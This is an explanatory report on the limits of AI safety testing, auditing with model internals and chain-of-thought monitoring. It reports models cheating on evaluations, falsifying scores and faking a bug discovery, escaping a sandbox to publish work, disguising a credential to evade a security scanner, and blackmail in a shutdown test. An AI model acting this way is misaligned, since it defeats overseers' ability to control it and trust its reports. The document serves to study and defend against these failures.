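The rule of three applies only to requests like those in the test. If a model fails on almost every request of one kind and the test contains none of that kind, the test will find no failures, however large it is. The failure rate in use will then depend on how often people make such requests. Bengio and colleagues give a realistic example, in which a model's safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that was uncommon in its training data. Ten thousand tests in English without a failure put no limit on how often the model fails in such a language.

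Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real requests. The benchmarks can still be useful, since their designers wanted to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. No one knows whether they succeeded, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

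Repetition also makes a test set less informative. Testers often write many versions of one request from a template, and a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the rest. If 10,000 prompts come in groups of 25, and results within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, the test set provides about as much information as 2,900 independent prompts.

Drawing tests from past use can make them more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave after launch. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, and for GPT-5.4 they made their predictions before they knew the outcome. The conversations came only from users who had agreed to let them be used to improve the models. The data excluded business customers, developers who reach the models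 through their own software, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A forecast based on such data applies mainly to ordinary chat, though much of the current concern is about agents.

Even realistic tests can miss failures that nobody has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compare the tester to a naturalist estimating the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. A classic method, the Good–Turing estimator, calculates this chance by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If 1,000 test sessions turn up 20 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 2 per cent.

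Developers rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They watch the results and stop when they are satisfied, which may be when the numbers happen to look good. Li and colleagues devised an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and this limit is valid whenever the developer stops. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was also tighter than the standard Good–Turing limit. The developer still has to decide when two failures are of the same kind. They must also either sample tasks as they occur in use or know how the sample differs, and that information may not exist for a new product with no users.

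### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester can learn more from each prompt by running it many times. A model that refuses a request on the first try may still comply once in every thousand tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, used such probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet appeared. The paper calls the chance that a prompt produces a given bad output the prompt's elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a model that handles more requests will receive more extreme prompts.

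To forecast how extreme, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then use a result from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts:

ψ(*n*) ≈ *c* + *d* ln *n*

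Here ψ(*n*) is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The researchers fit *c* and *d* to the ten highest scores in a small test, extend the line to a much larger number of prompts, and convert the result back into a probability.

In the main experiment, the researchers generated prompts asking for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the most effective prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit a harmful output. They tested two Claude models, each before and after safety training. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of useful instructions in general.

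The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was much larger, about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed badly. Most of those misses involved very small probabilities, and the average error in the probability itself stayed below 0.02. Underestimating the risk gives a developer false confidence. The method did so in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

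The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, sampling complete answers and counting any that contained a key piece of information. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts. In a third experiment, they varied the standing instructions that a business might give a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probability of the worst answer was off by 0.05 on average. A developer would most want a forecast when the small test had shown no bad choices, but for those questions the error rose to 0.14.

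These results are useful, but they extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude. A service that handles billions of requests a day receives at least six orders of magnitude more prompts than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users will find new uses for it.

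*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a different way to estimate the rate of very rare failures from far fewer samples. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. They sample from that version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the original would give an answer once in a million tries and the unsafe version once in 100, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a black-box tester lacks.

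### Whether a cheat counts as a success

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the score depended almost entirely on one marking decision. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

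METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts a cheat as a failure, but this may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had not found the shortcut. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a skill that the task was not meant to measure. Discarding the attempt left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

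METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but the test contributed little to it. If a regulator had written "a time horizon above 40 hours" into a rule, the model would have been below the limit, above it or far above it, depending on a choice that the rule did not cover.

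The cheating also gave METR some reassurance, because if OpenAI could detect and report such obvious misbehaviour, it would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator cannot tell good behaviour from better concealment in an ordinary pre-release test, and METR believes that telling them apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

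### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A tester who uses test results to predict how a model will behave in real use has to assume that it behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because someone is checking, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, so the results can overstate or understate how well it behaves in real use.

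In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. They scored the answers by the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

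These scores depend on details of the method. Some questions worked well for one model and barely better than chance for another, so the researchers chose a separate set for each model. Every judge, whichever company had made it, rated records of Claude models as more like real use. In that part of the study, which model produced a record accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

Another approach is to count how often a model remarks in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Such counts give only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without writing it down. Models that don't reason in text before answering mention the possibility of a test less than 1 per cent of the time.

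Neither measurement shows how much a model's behaviour changes once it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing behaviour in response as separate questions. It warns that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which aspect of awareness the testers measured.

If awareness does change behaviour, running more tests will not help. The rule of three assumes that each test gives independent evidence, but a model that recognises every test and responds to them all in the same way gives the tester, in effect, one observation repeated many times. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, in a statement quoted by NPR, that testers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

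### Failures that appeared only in use

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a new general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. It had also been through OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations, but these had not captured the problems that followed, which OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes.

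In one case, OpenAI staff set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entrants had to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. Its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to prevent outside access, should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a vulnerability after about an hour and published the work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

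In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

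OpenAI's controls had mostly judged one action at a time, and many of the steps looked acceptable by themselves. Its tests had the same weakness because they were written for short tasks, which give a model few chances to keep trying after an obstacle. The rule of three could not be applied to this kind of use, however many tests OpenAI ran, because the tests had sampled a different kind.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that its models retained instructions less well over long sessions and trained the new model to retain them better. It also gave users more control over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. It tested the changes by recreating a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed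 to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers on the internal network without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and evaluated the safeguards itself, and it tested them on situations it already knew about. The model might next fail in a quite different way.

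### What testing does well

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should release a model to a few people first, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it. This approach is sensible for mistakes that a company can undo, but much less reassuring for harms that are severe the first time they happen, or for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can take back downloaded weights.

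The case for testing is still strong. A reproducible failure proves that the model can fail in that way, though even a long series of clean results can't rule it out. Testers found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating without knowing what in its weights caused it. They can also turn a fault they find into a new test, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. OpenAI reports that when a model improved on tests derived from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use, which is some evidence that test results carry over to real use.

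Evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 described limits to what their tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said it was "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel of Stanford University said that people had not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said that each step from a single model to a full system to a group of interacting agents adds more sources of variation, and called the result "a mess".

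They did not conclude that the results are worthless. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit AI research group, considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its systems. Mallen believes there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. This important finding came from observing behaviour, but it applies to current models, and testers will have to establish it again for later ones.

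Kaur proposes that companies match their claims to the number and kind of tests they ran. After 520 clean tests, a company should report that the failure rate is probably below one in 174 for requests of the kind it tested, not just that it observed no harmful outputs. For harms too rare to catch with any practical number of tests, it should acknowledge that clean results cannot show that the system is safe, and name the other evidence it relies on.

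## Auditing with access to a model's internals

An auditor who can look inside a model can go beyond behavioural tests. The model's internal activity may show signs of a problem that its answers have not revealed, and its training records may show where the problem came from. The developer has to grant this access, and nobody can yet fully interpret the evidence it provides.

### Levels of access

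Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor chooses | Run standard tests, write attacks by hand or search for them by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide attacks |
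| De facto white-box | The results of any analysis the auditor asks to run on the model | Everything that white-box access allows, except copying the weights |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, and the freedom to retrain the model | Calculate attacks, study the model's internal workings and bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results and details of use | Check the data and methods, and design better tests |

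Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds of access. An auditor who has every document but cannot query the model cannot test it, and one who has the weights may know nothing about the training data. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading systems had received only black-box access and a few documents.

### What queries alone can miss

While lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that "there will always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, since the program that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network has learned. But what it has learned is stored in the weights, and an auditor who has them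 can still run every input/output test.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model have to guess which inputs matter, so they are likely to miss unusual failures, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular phrase. These auditors also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks every harmful answer, they learn nothing about what the model would produce without the filter.

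Query-only audits can also mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to the test cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking the model to explain itself does not help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their decisions.

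White-box access makes attacks stronger because the auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and change the input in the most damaging direction. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this calculation on an open-weight model and trying the resulting text on the closed ones. An auditor with the closed model's weights could run the calculation on that model itself. The auditor could also disturb the model's internal activity directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger with any text.

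*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits, but only as the minimum for any audit. These audits work on models of any design, are easy to repeat, and carry fewer security risks than deeper access. The paper also says their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That was always a strong claim, and it is harder to accept now that models can often recognise a test.

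### Running analyses without copying the weights

Developers worry that deeper audits will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose that an auditor work through a controlled service that runs analyses on the developer's own computers and returns only the results. In one version, the auditor writes and debugs the analysis with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real ones.

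Withholding the weights does not always protect them. If one layer of a network multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*, an auditor who sees *x* and *y* for enough different inputs can solve for *W*. But sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else decides.

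Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors routinely handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and legal rules on conflicts of interest. An AI company's own staff may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, since rivals regularly try to hire them. Companies may also restrict access because an audit could expose weaknesses they would rather not disclose.

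### Reading internal activity

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Most white-box tools are meant to turn these numbers into something a person can understand.

A probe is the simplest of these tools. An auditor collects examples of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest answers, and records the model's activations *h* for each. The auditor then fits a set of numbers *w* and *b* so that a weighted sum separates the two kinds:

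score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

If a probe scores a new answer as dishonest, the answer deserves a closer look. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of models, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert" to probes because they are simple, boring and effective.

A probe detects only the property that the auditor thought to look for. It may also detect information that the model encodes but does not use, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) notes.

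Casper and colleagues describe how a probe could provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably cannot adjust its answers to that information. This is better evidence than a set of unbiased answers. But the auditor must show that the classifier would have detected the information if it were there, and a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of the activations can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

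Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), explains that models pack in more concepts than they have neurons by storing each concept across a combination of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the activations *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. If *ĥ* is the rebuilt version, training minimises

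|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction, while the sum penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. People or another AI model then examine the text that activates each feature most strongly and name the feature. Anthropic has found features for hedging or hesitating and for genres of music that express discontent.

Researchers have found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the features found would be 3 per cent or less of the total.

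### Changing the model to test it

A feature may be active while a model gives a bad answer without contributing to that answer. Researchers can test whether it contributes by strengthening or weakening the feature, which is called steering, and checking whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model talks about, but it does not rule out other effects.

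Auditors can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. This can bring out an ability that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a few examples are enough to bring out an ability, the model almost certainly had it already, but if it takes thousands, the model may have learned it from the fine-tuning. This test is especially relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it the same way.

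To search the training data, an auditor needs outside-the-box access rather than access to the weights. Researchers have found hateful and sexual material, including material related to child abuse, in widely used datasets whose builders had overlooked it. An auditor can also look for copyrighted works or for text that an attacker planted to corrupt the model. Records of the training method are useful too. For example, if they show that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training examples, the auditor knows which biases to test for. It is easier to trace a known problem to its source this way than to predict a new one.

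### The hidden-objective experiment

To test whether auditors can use these tools successfully, researchers need a model with a problem they already know about. Samuel Marks and colleagues made one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second AI model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to exploit these biases and to hide this from users.

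Four teams, with either black-box or white-box access, then searched for the objective without being told what it was. This was harder than spotting odd behaviour, because a team that noticed chocolate in a banana bread recipe still had to work out the objective that connected it with the bottled water.

Three of the four teams succeeded. Amodei describes an Anthropic exercise of this kind in which several teams found the planted problem, some using interpretability tools. The experiment also introduced two useful methods that don't require access to activations. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes in another role.

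Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and their access differed. Even if the teams had been interchangeable, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

When researchers plant an aim in a model, they can score auditors against a known answer. Such tests show that people can sometimes uncover an aim that a model is trained to hide, but they are much weaker evidence about aims that arise by accident in ordinary training. A planted aim comes from a short, narrow round of extra training, so it may leave clearer traces than one that emerged gradually across many tasks. Auditors of a commercial model also do not know whether it has a hidden aim.

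### A benchmark of planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into the program. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. One had the model imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the other also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination.

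The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
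| Completing a reply that the auditor has begun, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools are all black-box methods, so deeper access does not necessarily produce better audits. They still require more access than an ordinary chat product offers, since customers usually cannot remove the chat format. Without the helper model, these tools did no better than chat alone, because the agent used them too little or badly. Steering models towards honesty made audits worse because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

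White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had only imitated evasive answers. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. The best black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16. White-box tools made the agent slightly worse than chat alone on the models that the researchers had penalised for confessing.

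The agent was part of the problem. In the model that cheated at coding problems, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have succeeded with the same evidence.

The average success rate across tools fell from 51.3 per cent for the easiest models to 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. Nobody knows which of these groups future frontier models will resemble. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

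Black-box methods do not always perform best. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. This may be because a model that hides a skill can give much the same answers as one that lacks it. The game involved ten models and one team of auditors. The researchers used several promising techniques, including probes and sparse autoencoders, only after the game had ended, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that success with this knowledge is not strong evidence that auditors would have found the right models without it.

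### Words a model has not written

By 2026 developers had begun to use interpretability tools on models they were preparing to release. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic calls its use of these tools experimental. The tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles; an activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

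The *Verbalizable Representations* researchers also examined cases from the Opus 4.6 audit, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. It translates activations into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later. The researchers first measure how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer. They average this effect over a thousand varied prompts, which gives a table of numbers *J* for each layer. They then apply *J* to the activations *h* and use the model's own final step, *U*, to convert the result into a score for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary:

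word scores = *U* × norm(*J* × *h*)

Here "norm" rescales the numbers to a standard size. The averaging separates words the model is generally ready to use from words that suit only one sentence.

In one case, Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in a large codebase. When it failed, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before any word for deception appeared in its text. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false figures.

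The lens can also help show how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. They found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in its activations, then removed the components corresponding to these and similar words. The model identified the scenario as a test in its written reasoning in 71 per cent of runs before the change and 3 per cent after it. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the change and 13 of 180 after it.

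In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising a test. However, a tester who could only query the original model would have seen no blackmail. The altered model is also not the one people use, and removing so many related concepts may have affected its behaviour in other ways.

The researchers also applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had built. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. This result is impressive, but the researchers already knew the objective and which two words to count. The other top words included "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor without that knowledge might not have realised that "reward" and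 "bias" mattered.

Some of the lens's outputs make no sense to a human reader. The method covers only concepts that a single token in the model's vocabulary can express, and it does not show how the concepts relate to one another. It might list "user", "deceive" and "protect" without showing who is protecting or deceiving whom. Outsiders can try the method on open-weight models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. They would need access from Anthropic to repeat the Opus 4.6 analysis.

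### Explanations that sound right

Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences instead of lists of words. One model describes an activation in text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Developers train the two together to minimise the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors commonly use these autoencoders before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, they revealed cases in which the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader without acknowledging this in its output, although the prompt had not mentioned grading.

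The descriptions are easy to read, which makes their errors more dangerous. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that the training method does not penalise false additions. If the second model rebuilds the activation equally well from "the model suspects a test" and "the model suspects a test and plans to cheat", the training does not favour the shorter description, and an auditor could report a plan that never existed. An apparent remedy, training the audited model so that its activations match the reconstructions, removes information that a probe could previously read. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* instead adds training against unsupported claims.

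*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the AI models used as judges in Anthropic's assessment came largely from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper claims only that some of the assessment's conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, and does not claim that the model is unsafe.

### Showing that nothing is there

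An auditor who finds a suspicious feature can test it by steering the model or by asking better questions. It is much harder to know what to conclude from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. An audit finds such objectives 58 per cent of the time, the best rate in *AuditBench*, and never accuses an innocent model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model still has a hidden objective is

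(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

If the audit detects only 22.2 per cent of hidden objectives, as the average tool did on the hardest models, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10 to about 8 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate for a real commercial model.

Running several tools helps only if they fail on different models. In *AuditBench*, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group of models, so five clean results on such a model might provide little more evidence than one.

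Auditors can also miss a problem by looking in the wrong place. Researchers used the Jacobian lens to study a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the model's activations as it began to answer. On other kinds of request, the lens showed no sign of the problem, even before any safety training. The researchers acknowledge that a model might also perform a well-practised harmful behaviour automatically, without using the part of its activity that the lens can read.

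Casper and colleagues hope that an auditor who thoroughly understands a model's computations could predict how it will act across broad classes of input, and so provide evidence that it won't fail in a particular way. Researchers have managed this only for simple tasks.

### The dispute between Amodei and Nanda

Amodei argues that a model's outward behaviour is the least trustworthy evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. His long-term aim is a kind of brain scan for models that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In his own, more cautious forecast, he bet strongly that the field would produce a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five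 to ten years, but he worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

Nanda replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks that people who hold this view apply a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability tools, which also make errors and miss things. He does not expect either approach to be highly reliable against AI far more capable than people, unless there is a breakthrough. He still wants to use interpretability alongside other methods because it may catch problems they miss. He first presented the essay as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path, but later added a correction because Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim.

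The positions in the two essays are closer than the titles imply. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. A scan that found nine out of ten problems would meet a goal of detecting most of them, but its 10 per cent chance of missing a catastrophic one would be a hundred times what Nanda's figure allows.

Readers commenting on Nanda's essay discussed how anyone could prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception. One proposed running only the part that researchers understand. If they could explain 99.9 per cent of a model, they could discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they address, and that even an apparently complete explanation could include features that researchers had slightly misinterpreted.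 A third favoured looking inside models because companies train commercial ones intensively to sound friendly. Their statements may therefore be less revealing than those made in research experiments, and their internal activity may be comparatively more trustworthy.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (December 2025) explained that his team had given up trying to understand models completely and now chooses work that it can test on current models and connect to a specific safety goal. He drew on an Anthropic study of models recognizing that they were being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

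The results from 2026 support parts of both arguments. As Amodei had hoped, the Jacobian lens exposed concealed reasoning that an auditor could not have seen in the model's answers. But no tool has come close to the reliability that Nanda doubted such tools could reach, and *AuditBench* shows that an audit's success depends heavily on how the model learned its hidden behaviour.

Amodei did not want governments to require companies to examine their models with interpretability methods yet, because it was unclear what such a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether an audit that found no problems involved a thorough search or a few days of questioning the model.

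## Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many recent models do part of their reasoning in ordinary language, working through a problem in text before they answer or act. This text is called the model's chain of thought. A company's safety staff can read it, or have another model read it, without having to interpret the model's activations, which takes special tools.

Researchers first obtained chains of thought by prompting chat models to "think step by step". Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In the simplest version of this training, software scores only the final answer, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever reasoning led to a good score.

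### Why hard tasks require written steps

Most frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information travels up the stack but cannot return to a lower layer until the model has produced a token. That token then goes in at the bottom, and the model can build on it, much as a person doing long division builds on what they have written on scratch paper. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most about 100 steps in sequence before it writes a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible sequence grows to about 100,000 steps.

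About 40 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough. They believe people can usually understand this text because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. They also expect many of the most severe harms to require long reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But a model trusted with high-stakes decisions might do serious damage through a simple action that needs little reasoning.

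On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, without needing to. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour in the written reasoning, but harmless-looking text is weak evidence of safety, since the model could have done the relevant reasoning in its activations.

### How a monitor raises an alert

The monitor is usually another language model. It receives the monitored model's chain of thought and instructions about what to look for, often along with the user's request and that model's actions. If it finds something suspicious, the system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review.

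In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor stronger reasoning models for reward hacking on coding tasks. A model reward hacks when it exploits a flaw in how its work is graded instead of doing the task. Monitoring the chain of thought was far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Models that misbehave often state their intention, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and a weaker model can recognise a stated plan that it could not have devised.

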